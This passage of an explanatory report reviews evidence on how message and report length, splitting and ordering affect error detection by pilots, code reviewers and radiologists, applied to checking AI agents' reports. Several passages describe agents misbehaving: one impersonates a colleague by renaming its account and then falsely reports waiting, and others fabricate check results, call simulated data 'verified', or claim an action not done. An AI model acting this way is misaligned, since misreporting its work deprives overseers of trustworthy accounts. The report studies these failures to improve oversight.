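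The experiment also compared ways of saying numbers. US controllers normally gave them digit by digit, as in "one three thousand", but many believed pilots would find "thirteen thousand" easier to grasp. Bürki-Cohen found no general benefit from grouping digits, although it seemed to help slightly with speeds. Saying the number twice, once in each format, seemed worthwhile.

*Improving Pilot/Air Traffic Control Voice Communication in General Aviation* (Prinzo and Morrow, 2002) also found only limited evidence that grouping helps. In the study, 24 pilots flew a simulator, and half heard each format.

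Bürki-Cohen concluded that controllers who put more than three numbers in one message may save no time, because of the errors and repeats that follow. This differs from the similar three-topic limit because a message on one topic can contain several numbers, as some route clearances do.

### How well does working memory explain the errors?

Researchers usually attribute these errors to the limits of working memory, which holds words and numbers while people use them. As Prinzo and colleagues explain, the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956 that people can hold seven items, give or take two. An item can be a chunk of any size. Someone learning Morse code first hears separate dots and dashes, but with practice hears letters and then whole words, so the same number of chunks holds much more of the message.

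Alan Baddeley, another psychologist, added that sounds begin to fade from memory after about two seconds unless a person silently repeats them, so words that take longer to say are harder to remember. New speech can also overwrite sounds already in memory. A pilot who is still repeating the altitude to himself may forget it when the controller starts giving the radio frequency.

This explanation fits some of the results well. If people can hold about three instructions in memory, errors should rise sharply with a fourth, as they did in the 2006 study. It would also explain why pilots drop words such as "point" and keep the digits, since this leaves them less to remember and loses nothing important.

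The results on number formats fit less well. Neither experiment found much benefit from grouping numbers, although "thirteen" is one chunk and "one three" is two, so grouped numbers should be noticeably easier to remember. Saying a number twice appeared to help, even though the longer message should add to the load. Perhaps a second hearing refreshes the memory or gives the pilot another chance to catch the number.

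Miller's chunks could also explain why errors in control towers hardly rose with length, because a familiar set of taxi instructions may take up only one or two chunks. But the idea is hard to disprove, because it can explain both a rise in errors with the number of pieces (the message exceeded the pilot's capacity) and no rise (the pilot chunked it). None of the tape studies measured chunks separately, so they can't confirm the explanation or rule it out.

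### Long messages at difficult moments

In the 2006 study, errors rose with the number of topics when pilots were approaching an airport, but not noticeably when they were leaving one. Memory limits alone can't explain this difference, because pilots have the same memory in both cases. On approach, however, they are also working through checklists and preparing to land.

Controllers may also send longer messages under pressure. Prinzo and colleagues note that some controllers put more into each transmission so they can speak less often on a crowded frequency. In the 2009 study, controllers at the Chicago and Los Angeles centres also sent longer messages to arriving aircraft than to other traffic. If long messages tend to reach pilots who are already busy, workload causes some of the errors that seem to come from length.

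Long messages also differ in content. In the 2006 figures, pilots made errors reading back 29% of the 486 four-topic messages that contained only instructions, but 9% of the 90 that combined instructions with advice about nearby traffic or air pressure. The second figure is based on only eight errors, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance alone. Many of the instruction-only messages were probably approach clearances, in which the controller permits the pilot to begin the approach to a runway and often adds a speed or altitude to hold until a named point. Such conditions are easy to leave out of a readback.

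Bürki-Cohen chose the length of each message in the experiment, so busy moments could not explain the results. The pilots made few errors, even with five unpredictable pieces of information and no notes. But they weren't also flying an aircraft, and the experiment had no messages with one or two pieces as a baseline. Together, the experiment and the recordings make it likely that adding information causes some errors, especially beyond about three instructions. They don't show how much of the eightfold difference in Cardosi's study would remain if every pilot were equally busy.

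### Reading is different from listening

An agent report stays on the screen, so a reader who forgets a price can look at it again. The advice to stop at three topics is for people who hear a message once and must act on it within seconds, so it doesn't imply that the office manager's venue report, with about sixteen pieces of information, is five times too long. Prinzo and colleagues suggest sending complicated instructions to a cockpit display, where pilots could read them or see them on a map.

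Memory still matters when a reader has to compare two statements that are far apart, such as the claim about the cheapest venue and the missing Park Hotel price. The manager can scroll back to the claim, but she will only do so if something reminds her of it. Bürki-Cohen's pilots often realised they had lost a number and asked for it again, but a reader who has forgotten a claim may not realise there is anything to look up.

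The findings apply more directly when an agent speaks its report, for example to someone who is driving. It would make sense for the agent to give two or three results at a time, wait for a reply, and repeat any important number. No study described here tested this with an AI agent, but the listener would rely on memory much as a pilot does.

Each item added to a radio message gives the pilot one more thing to remember and usually doesn't help them judge whether the rest is right. A longer written report, however, might include a source, a calculation or a test result that exposes an error in the answer. Extra length in a report could therefore make errors easier or harder to find.

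## Do longer written reports hide more errors, and does splitting them help?

A longer report usually hides more errors because it makes more claims. Splitting it leaves the number of claims unchanged, so splitting helps only if it makes the errors easier to find. Most of the evidence comes from programmers reviewing other people's code. They miss more errors in large changes than in small ones, but in the one experiment that split a change in two, reviewers found no more errors.

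### How undetected errors add up

Suppose a report makes n claims, each claim is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer misses a wrong claim with probability m. The chance that a given claim is both wrong and missed is pm. If the claims are independent, the chance of at least one undetected error in the report is 1 − (1 − pm)^n. The table uses invented values, with p = 0.02 throughout.

| Claims in the report | Share of errors the reviewer misses | Chance of at least one undetected error |
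|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 4% |
| 50 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 60% | 45% |

The rise from 4% to 33% comes entirely from the extra claims, since the reviewer is just as likely to spot each error. The further rise to 45% happens because each error is harder to find in the longer report.

Suppose the agent delivers the 50 claims as ten reports of five. Each report has only a 4% chance of hiding an error, but the person needs all ten to be right, and the chance that at least one hides an error is still 33%. Splitting would lower the overall chance only if it lowered m. For example, lowering m from 60% to 40% would take the overall chance from 45% back to 33%.

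Another remedy is to cut claims. A report of five claims is less likely to contain an error the reviewer misses than one of 50, but if the agent still made the other 45 choices and acted on them, the reviewer can't check them. To lower the risk for a 50-claim report to 4% without cutting anything, the reviewer would have to miss only 4% of errors.

Real errors often come in clusters. In the venue report, a wrong catering price would also make the total wrong. Clustering usually makes a report less likely to contain any hidden errors, but it doesn't change the average number of hidden errors, n × p × m. For 50 claims, that average is 0.4 per report if the reviewer misses 40% of errors and 0.6 if the reviewer misses 60%.

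In the formula, n is the number of claims. If an agent adds a source to each of five claims, the report gets longer but n stays the same, and m may fall if the reviewer opens the sources.

### Finding the same error in a small change and a large one

To learn whether m rises with length, researchers need to put the same kind of error into short and long material. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli did this in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* with 50 developers, 46 of them professionals. Each developer reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The changes contained a few original errors and many that the researchers planted.

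One kind of planted error, the swap, appeared in both the small change and one of the large ones. In a swap, the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. In the small change, a function that moves a column expects the old position first, but the code that calls it gives the new position first. A reviewer has to compare two separate pieces of code to notice the swap.

In the small change, 38 of the 50 developers found the swap. The large change contained two swaps. 19 developers found the first and 16 found the second, so the miss rate rose from 24% to 62% and 68%. Of the 12 developers who had missed the swap in the small change, only one found the first swap in the large change, and only one found the second.

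The share of all errors missed also rose, although the three changes contained different mixtures of errors.

| | Small change | Large change with the swaps | Other large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Separate pieces of code | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Errors | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average review time | 8 minutes | 24 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Average share of errors missed | 41% | 65% | 65% |

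Tiredness could explain some of the difference, because everyone reviewed the small change first, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Developers hurried their second large review, spending an average of 21 minutes on it compared with 30 on their first. Yet those who saw the swaps in their second large review found them about as often as those who saw them in their first (18 times out of a possible 50, compared with 17).

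Length is harder to separate from complexity. The large changes had more complicated logic as well as more lines, and Baum and colleagues treat the two together because they usually rise together. Line count alone would not have predicted that developers missed the same share of errors in both large changes. The second had fewer than half as many lines as the first, but more separate pieces and more complicated logic.

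Of the 92 people who submitted a review of the small change, 24 dropped out during the first large review and 13 during the second. Most were volunteers working online, who could quit without consequences. Someone at work who loses patience with a long report may approve it instead, and a study that counts only completed reviews would miss that.

### Evidence from real code reviews

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found a similar pattern in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. The study compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. The best predictor of the outcome was the number of directories (folders of code) that a change touched. Reviewers were less likely to catch the defect when a change touched more directories (odds ratio 0.76, where 1 would mean no relationship).

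The comparison is useful because every review in it had a real defect to find. But nobody assigned the changes at random, and those that touch many directories may contain subtler defects. Reviewers were also more likely to catch a defect if they had often reviewed the same file before, while their overall reviewing experience made no difference. A change that spans many directories is more likely to include files the reviewer doesn't know, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the apparent effect of size.

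Older studies mostly agree that reviewers do worse on large code changes. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a study by dos Santos and Nunes in which reviews of larger changes were less effective on every measure. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites other studies with similar results and notes that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change.

The best-known advice on size is that reviewers should look at no more than 200 lines of code at a time, or 400 at most. This advice rests on weaker evidence, a study by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. According to CM Crossroads, the study measured how many defects reviewers found per line of code, and this number fell as changes got larger.

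Defects found per line can fall even if reviewers miss the same share. Suppose a reviewer finds two of the four errors in a 100-line change, and two of the four errors in a 1,000-line change that is mostly existing code moved to a new file. The number found per line is ten times lower in the second change, but the miss rate is 50% in both. Without knowing how many errors the code contained, a researcher can't tell a careless review from a review of code with few errors. The 400-line limit may still be sensible, but the study doesn't establish that, and the limit has no obvious equivalent in pages or claims.

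### Time and memory

Reviewers may miss more in longer material because they don't give it proportionately more time. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, the longest code change had 16 times as many lines as the small one, but developers spent less than three times as long reviewing it. Some of those lines were moved code that needed little attention.

The best evidence on prose documents is old. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, analysed 340 reviews at a Lucent telecoms site in Nuremberg. The reviews covered 145 specifications (documents that set out what a piece of software must do), 94 designs and 101 pieces of code. A typical specification was 24 pages long, and reviewers read it individually before meeting to discuss it.

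Laitenberger and colleagues found that length explained only about 3% of the variation in reviewers' preparation time for specifications, compared with 8% for code and 24% for designs. Preparation time predicted the number of defects found better than length did. For specifications, an increase of one standard deviation in preparation time went with an increase of 0.77 standard deviations in defects found, compared with 0.24 for the same increase in length. The gap was smaller for code, and the two figures were almost equal for designs. The analysis used logarithms of length, preparation time and defects found.

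Preparation time also levelled off as documents grew, which Laitenberger and colleagues attribute to fatigue. If reviewers spend little more time on a 100-page document than on a 20-page one, they give each page much less attention, and m probably rises. The data can't confirm this, because nobody knows how many defects the reviewers missed. Reviewers may also have spent longer on some documents because they kept finding defects in them.

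Baum and colleagues also tested whether working memory was another explanation. They asked 45 of their developers to remember letters while doing sums, a standard test of working memory. Developers with higher scores tended to find more of the errors that required them to combine several pieces of code, though the correlation was modest (0.24). For errors visible in one place, the correlation was essentially zero (−0.01).

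This fits the idea that readers need memory mainly to compare statements that are far apart. A longer report gives them more earlier claims to remember, so length may make contradictions harder to find without making a wrong price harder to check. Few studies separate these two kinds of error, and a single miss rate for a long report wouldn't show the difference.

### Longer answers from an AI system

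Code changes and specifications get longer mainly because they contain more to check, but AI systems can also produce longer text without adding anything useful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024), people read a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with explanations, and judged how likely the answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

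People who trust a long explanation more will probably reject fewer wrong answers, so padding could raise m without changing n. They will probably reject fewer correct answers too. But the experiment used single answers, and a long explanation of one answer may affect readers differently from a report with 50 claims. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people judged the answers more accurately when the explanation's wording reflected the model's confidence, so wording matters as well as length.

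AI reviewers can react to length in the opposite way. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested six language models that approve or reject an agent's planned actions, such as exchanging a shop customer's item. The researchers wrote pairs of plans that differed only in the last action, which was correct in one and wrong in the other. They then showed each model the last one, two, three, five or eight actions.

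When Llama 3.3 70B saw two actions from the shop, it rejected 80% of the faulty plans and 19% of the correct ones. When it saw eight, it rejected 97% of the faulty plans and 94% of the correct ones. Counting only the faulty plans it rejected would make the longer reviews look better, even though the model could barely tell faulty plans from correct ones. Newer models did much better on short plans but failed in the same way on long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 98.5% of faulty plans and 3% of correct ones when it saw one action, and rejected every plan when it saw eight.

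Length was only part of the problem. The agent had not yet carried out any of the actions under review, so a model that saw eight actions couldn't see the results of the first seven. Han and colleagues scored how well a model told faulty plans from correct ones by subtracting the share of correct plans rejected from the share of faulty plans rejected. When they gave Llama the missing results, its score for eight actions rose from 0.04 to 0.49, compared with 0.60 for two. The findings are useful to anyone who uses a language model to check an agent's plans, but they are not evidence about human reviewers. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people became more trusting as the text grew longer.

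### When the number of reports grows

Too many reports can also overload a reviewer, even if each one is short. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The study analysed 196,212 code changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

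The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of changes reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

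Human review misses every error in a change that nobody reviews. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of the errors in the changes they do review. If the share of changes that people review fell from 89% to 68% and reviewers still missed 40%, the overall human miss rate would rise from 47% to 59%. The AI reviewers may have caught some of those errors, but He and colleagues didn't measure how many.

The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. warn that both measures overlook many defects. People don't undo a change because of an error they haven't noticed, and the company may have used AI more for safer changes. The study therefore shows that people reviewed a smaller share of the code, but not that more errors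 got through.

Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-authored work in particular. After the order to double output, changes labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other changes of similar size, and they received about 9% more human comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted changes by contributor, which suggests that a minority of prolific contributors account for it.

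Other studies differ on how much work each review takes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to final acceptance.

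These results suggest that splitting alone doesn't solve overload. Half of the company's changes in April 2026 had 61 lines or fewer, well below the 200-line limit, yet human review still declined. An agent that splits one long report into ten short ones gives its reviewer just as much to read.

### An experiment on splitting

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested splitting directly. In the study, 28 professional developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a simple arcade game. The changes served two unrelated purposes, giving an enemy new behaviour and reorganising existing code. Half of the participants received all the changes together, and the other half received them split by purpose. The researchers had planted three errors.

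| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 |
| Planted errors found, in total | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms, in total | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements, in total | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Splitting did not help participants find more errors, and the small difference in favour of the combined change could easily be due to chance. The groups also understood the purpose of the changes equally well. The fall in false alarms was the only statistically significant difference in the table. If it is real, reviewers of the split change raised fewer unfounded objections with little or no increase in missed errors, which would be useful. But di Biase and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and a result based on seven false alarms needs repeating.

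With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The combined change was also short, so splitting it had little room to help. Baum and colleagues found their large difference between changes of 31 and 490 lines. Neither experiment tested whether splitting a 490-line change into small ones lowers the miss rate. An earlier study by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues describe as promising but preliminary, found that students did better on review tasks when changes were separated, and took about as long.

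Splitting a long report could help reviewers miss far fewer errors. The developers in Baum and colleagues' experiment missed 24% of the swaps in the small change and an average of 65% in the large one. If a report has 50 claims that are each wrong 2% of the time, these miss rates give a 21% and a 48% chance of at least one undetected error. Splitting would lower the chance from 48% to 21% only if length caused the whole difference in miss rates and reviewers stayed as alert for the last part as for the first.

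### What splitting can cost

An agent that sends each part as soon as it is ready interrupts the reviewer each time. Many users want to leave an agent running and come back later, so ten interruptions would remove much of the benefit of delegating. Even when all the parts arrive together, moving between them takes effort. In the splitting experiment, participants with two changes took a median of 375 seconds to find their second error, versus 222 seconds for those with one change. The researchers suspect that switching caused the delay, because participants had to close one change before opening the next, but the difference was not statistically significant.

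Sending parts during the work does let the person correct an early error before the agent builds on it. If the office manager learns that £25 is the half-day catering price before the agent compares the venues, the agent can use the right price from then on. Early review can therefore lower p for later claims as well as change m, but only if the agent waits for the answer, which brings back the interruption.

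Splitting can also remove context that the reviewer needs. Participants who received the split change spent more effort looking for related code elsewhere in the program. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) points out that reviewers often rely on knowledge of a project that the change doesn't contain, and cites earlier work linking reviewers' unfamiliarity with a part of the code to more defects after release. Someone who has followed a project for years may remember the missing context, but someone who asked an agent to research an unfamiliar market can't, so one section of the report may make little sense to them without the others.

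The most serious drawback of splitting a report is that it can hide contradictions. A report of 50 claims contains 1,225 possible pairs of claims. If the agent splits it into ten parts of five, only 100 of those pairs fall within a single part. Most pairs are unrelated, but a reader who checks each part separately will miss any contradiction in the other 1,125. The venue report has one such pair, the claim about the cheapest venue and the missing Park Hotel price.

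Reviewers may miss more contradictions between parts when a report is split, which can cancel the benefit of splitting. Suppose splitting the 50-claim report lowers the miss rate for ordinary errors from 60% to 40%, and the report has a 40% chance of containing a contradiction between parts. Suppose reviewers miss such a contradiction half the time in a single report and 90% of the time in a split one. The chance of at least one undetected error is then 56% for the single report and 57% for the split one. These values are invented, and no study here measures how often agents' reports contradict themselves.

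How the agent divides the report therefore matters. The combined change in di Biase and colleagues' experiment was suited to splitting because it dealt with two unrelated matters. Cutting a single argument into equal lengths would be riskier, because a claim and the evidence against it could end up in different parts. Baum and colleagues recommend placing related pieces of code as close together as possible, though their experiment did not reliably show that a better order improved reviews. The office manager's agent could send the seating question separately, because the choice between rows and desks doesn't affect the prices it compared. The three venues, their prices and the missing Park Hotel quote belong in the same part, because the claim about the cheapest venue depends on all of them.

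## Which parts of a report are most often missed or misread?

The evidence is too thin to rank the parts of an agent report by how often reviewers miss errors in them. The only study here of people checking an agent's work is a small one of a web agent, which shows what kinds of error they missed. Research on pilots, programmers and radiologists adds some detail about which items people mishear, and how an error's position, or the presence of a second error, affects whether people find it.

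### Three tasks for a web agent

In the first of their three Magentic-UI studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve people to give the agent three tasks and run them at the same time. They were familiar with AI agents but had never used this one. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser or try again. The researchers then checked the results by hand.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
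|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These figures are failure rates for the person and the agent together, not the rates at which people missed errors. A participant who noticed an error but couldn't get the agent to fix it still ended up with a wrong result. The researchers also scored generously, counting the agent's default choices as correct when the participant hadn't asked for anything different.

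### How the aquarium answer went wrong

In the aquarium task, the agent had to look up prices and work out the difference in cost between day tickets and annual passes for two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old visiting four times in a year. In six attempts it couldn't find the child's price, so it used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

Suppose an adult day ticket costs $40, a child's ticket costs $25, the two-year-old gets in free and the family's passes cost $270 in total (these prices are invented). Four visits cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 25) = $420, so the passes save $150. If the agent guesses that the child's ticket costs $35, it calculates a cost of $460 for four visits and a saving of $190. The arithmetic is right and $190 is believable, so the reviewer can find the error only by checking where the $35 came from.

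The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, where the aquarium is, although residents could pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. If residents paid $30 for an adult ticket in the example, the true saving would be only $70.

Ticket prices also changed from day to day. The three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. The task had no single right answer until the participant chose which price to use, and someone who didn't know that prices varied couldn't make that choice.

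### Four kinds of missed content

The aquarium errors came from estimates and unstated assumptions. An agent uses an estimate when it can't find a fact, and in a report that estimate can look just like a price the agent did find. An assumption, such as one about the family's residency, may not appear in the report at all.

In the recipe task, incomplete searches looked complete, because a reader can't tell from a list of genuine recipes whether any are missing. In most of the wrong attempts, the agent didn't scroll down to the site's appetiser recipes, even though their heading was visible on the screen. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes, but knowingly accepted this small error as "probably good enough".

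The only failure in the pizza task was a false claim about an action. As mentioned earlier, the log recorded three items in the cart, but the cart held two.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent changed the name of the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone reading those updates would have assumed that the agent had asked Alex, and wouldn't have learned about the renamed account, which the agent never changed back.

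A fourth kind of error is a gap between parts, where each part of the work is right but the whole is missing something. The blog post *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right* describes eight agents that each converted a different collection of files. All eight accurately reported success, but none had updated the project's shared tracking document, because each left it alone in case the others were editing it. The user noticed the problem by reading the reports together. Since this is a single anecdote in which the user caught the error, it shows that such gaps occur but not that reviewers usually miss them.

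| Kind of error | Example | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate or unstated assumption | The child's ticket price, the family's residency | The source of the price, or a list of the agent's choices |
| Incomplete search presented as complete | The tuna appetisers | The recipe website |
| Claim of an action not done | The third item in the cart | The cart |
| Gap between parts | The tracking document | All the reports together, compared with what the project needed |

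The study is too small to show which kind of error people miss most. Three of six people noticed the estimated price, which is compatible with a true noticing rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The false claim about the cart occurred only once. The researchers didn't plant the errors, so the mix depended on what this agent got wrong on these three tasks.

How participants checked the agent's work helps explain why they missed such errors. Four focused on the final result instead of the trace, and four looked further only if something in the result seemed unlikely or wrong. Neither a saving of $190 nor a tidy list of recipes looks unlikely or wrong. Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said that this "kinda defeats the point", but trusted it anyway.

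### Where errors enter an agent's run

Wang and colleagues studied how agents go wrong rather than what reviewers miss. They took 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together, mostly to answer research questions, and traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it.

In 42% of the runs, that first error was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it never ran. In another 11%, an agent misread or ignored something it had seen. Most of the rest involved faulty tools, poor instructions or garbled messages between agents.

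Errors usually occurred early in the run. In the 88 runs where Wang and colleagues could measure this, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. A reviewer who reads only the last part of a trace will therefore often see the consequences of an error but not the error itself.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the contrary evidence and continued anyway. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A reviewer could have caught the problem from the note, but not from the word "verified" alone. The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show how many people would have read the note.

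In 25 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The researchers found these cases with a simple text search, so this result is more reliable than the others, for which they used an AI model, Claude, to trace the errors. No human checked how consistently Claude classified them. In 59% of the 88 runs, the step Claude chose was within one step of an earlier human label, although the human labels answered a slightly different question.

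Nobody has measured how often reviewers miss each kind of error, and even perfect counts of the agents' errors wouldn't show it. Suppose agents make 42 wrong decisions and misread 11 observations. With invented miss rates of 20% for wrong decisions and 80% for misread observations, reviewers would miss about eight wrong decisions and nine misread observations, even though the agents misread observations much less often.

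### What pilots misread

The errors described so far were in the agent's work or its account of that work. A reviewer can also misread a correct report. The best counts of which items people get wrong come from radio messages to pilots.

Of the 19 wrong readbacks in the control tower study, four or five confused left and right runways with the same number, and another six or seven involved taxi instructions. The study's summary gives the lower figures (21% and 32%), and its detailed table gives the higher ones (26% and 37%). The messages behind the taxi errors contained an average of six pieces of information.

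Another pilot in the tower recordings used the runway number in the heading. The controller assigned a heading of 135 and cleared the pilot to take off from runway 12, but the pilot read back a heading of 120. A reader of an agent report could similarly attribute one venue's price to another, particularly if the two appear close together.

*The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) reports larger numbers for aircraft flying between airports. Pilots read back 162 items with a wrong or reordered word or number. The table includes the topics with at least ten such errors.

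| Item | Times read back | Errors | Share of all errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio frequency | 1,158 | 49 | 30% | 4.2% |
| Altitude | 1,394 | 36 | 22% | 2.6% |
| Altitude restriction | 396 | 23 | 14% | 5.8% |
| Route or position | 650 | 17 | 10% | 2.6% |
| Altimeter setting | 244 | 15 | 9% | 6.1% |

Many of the errors involve altitudes, mainly because controllers mention them so often. Pilots were more than twice as likely to make an error when reading back an altimeter setting as when reading back a plain altitude. Errors were also more likely with altitude restrictions, such as an instruction to cross a named point at a certain height. The tower study doesn't report how often pilots read back each type of item, so we can't tell from its percentages whether runways and taxi instructions were especially difficult or just common.

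Pilots made 112 requests to repeat a message, and 67.5% of these concerned messages that contained the name of a place on the route or of an air traffic facility. Of the 28 requests to repeat one particular item, 12 were for routes, although pilots rarely read a route back wrongly. They seem to have known when they had missed an unfamiliar name, whereas someone who reads back a wrong frequency usually believes it is right.

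Names may be less troublesome than the 67.5% suggests. About half of the items that pilots read back were frequencies, routes or altitude restrictions, all of which often include a name, so many requests would have involved names anyway. Prinzo and colleagues still recommend that controllers repeat the names of places on a route and spell them out if necessary.

These error rates come from speech, so they don't carry over to written agent reports. The types of confusion may be more relevant. File names that differ by one word could be confused in the same way as left and right runways, and a figure can be repeated without its condition ("£25 a head for a half day"), just as an altitude can be repeated without the place where it applies. None of the agent studies described here measured how often reviewers misread an item that was stated correctly.

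### Does it matter where the error is?

Code review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's place in the list has little to do with its importance. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether file order affects what reviewers find. In an online experiment, 106 people reviewed five short files, with one error in the first file and a different error in the last. For some participants, the researchers swapped the two faulty files.

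In one error, a shop's code gave no discount to customers at membership level 2, although the documentation said levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off. When the file containing this error came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the error, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The chance of finding it was therefore about 41% lower when the file came last. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds, which is easy to mistake for a 64% lower chance.

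The other error added an extra charge to deliveries to the UK. Participants found it 52% of the time when it came first and 43% of the time when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore offers good evidence of a position effect for one error and very little for the UK charge. It doesn't rule out an effect for the UK charge, since the difference was in the same direction.

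Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they may have given the last file less attention. But about three quarters said the file's position made no difference to whether they found each error.

Fregnan and colleagues found the same pattern in reviewers' comments on 219,476 real code changes. Later files received fewer comments, even after accounting for the lines added and deleted in each file and whether it was a test file. Comments are only an indirect measure of caught errors, but *Does Order Matter?* looked at later bug fixes, using 330,343 changes to open-source projects. Files in first place needed a bug fix the next time someone changed them in 56.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for files in thirtieth place.

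That is a very small difference for such a large gap in position, and the measure is crude, because the study identified bug fixes by searching developers' descriptions of their changes for words such as "fix" and "error". Also, only large changes have a file in thirtieth place, and large changes may be riskier for other reasons.

None of the studies described here ran the equivalent experiment on agent reports. It would be easy to test by moving the same error between the beginning and end of a report. The result would matter because many reports open with the answer and leave the limitations until last. In the office manager's venue report, the missing Park Hotel price is noted on the final line. If readers of reports behave like the code reviewers, moving that line next to the claim about the cheapest venue would draw more attention to it and make the contradiction easier to see.

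### Can one error hide another?

Radiologists have worried since the 1960s that finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss a second. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed the tumour there, but a later scan revealed another cancer in her left breast. When doctors rechecked the mammogram, they found a sign of the second cancer that they had overlooked.

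A case like this can't prove that the first tumour caused the reader to miss the second, because the second may have been hard to see anyway. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that, under this effect, people are less likely to report abnormality B when A is also present than when B is there alone. To test for it, researchers need images with B alone and images with both A and B.

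Radiologists named the effect "satisfaction of search" because they thought people felt satisfied after finding something and stopped looking. According to the review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years. Researchers then timed radiologists reading chest X-rays with one abnormality or several. If finding the first abnormality had satisfied them, they should have finished sooner when there were several. They took the same amount of time, so some researchers now prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses".

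Stopping early may still explain some misses. In *Satisfaction of search*, a newer experiment with a task designed to resemble medical image reading, people who missed the second target tended to have stopped searching early. Requiring reviewers to keep looking would help those who stop too soon, but not those who look at the second error and fail to recognise it.

Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on code showed no sign that finding one error made people less likely to find the other. Of the 52 participants who found the discount error, 26 (50%) also found the delivery error, compared with 24 of the 54 (44%) who missed the discount error. But every participant's code contained both errors, so the researchers couldn't compare how often people found one error with and without the other present. Careful reviewers are also likely to find more errors overall, which could mask a modest effect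 of one error on finding the other.

The aquarium task happened to contain several problems. Of the twelve participants, three noticed the changing daily prices and two others noticed the residency assumption, but nobody noticed both. Chance would usually produce this result, since the expected overlap is only half a person, so it is little evidence that one problem hid the other.

This effect may depend on what reviewers of an agent's report do after they find the first error. If the office manager finds the wrong catering price, she has another chance to notice the missing hotel if she sends the whole report back and reads the new version from the beginning, but not if she just asks the agent to correct the price and accepts everything else. The agent studies described here didn't compare these two approaches, or test whether people find an error less often when a report contains another.

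## What does a readback between people catch, and what does it let through?

A readback catches a misunderstanding only if the receiver says the wrong thing aloud and the sender notices. Recordings from airport control towers suggest that readback missed more than half of pilots' misunderstandings, though pilots misunderstood few messages. When hospital staff read back telephoned test results, they reveal an error in roughly 4 to 11 of every 100 calls, but there is little evidence comparing error rates with and without readback. The senders in these settings usually knew what their message should be, so the evidence applies better to instructions for an AI agent than to the agent's report.

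### Send, repeat, compare, correct

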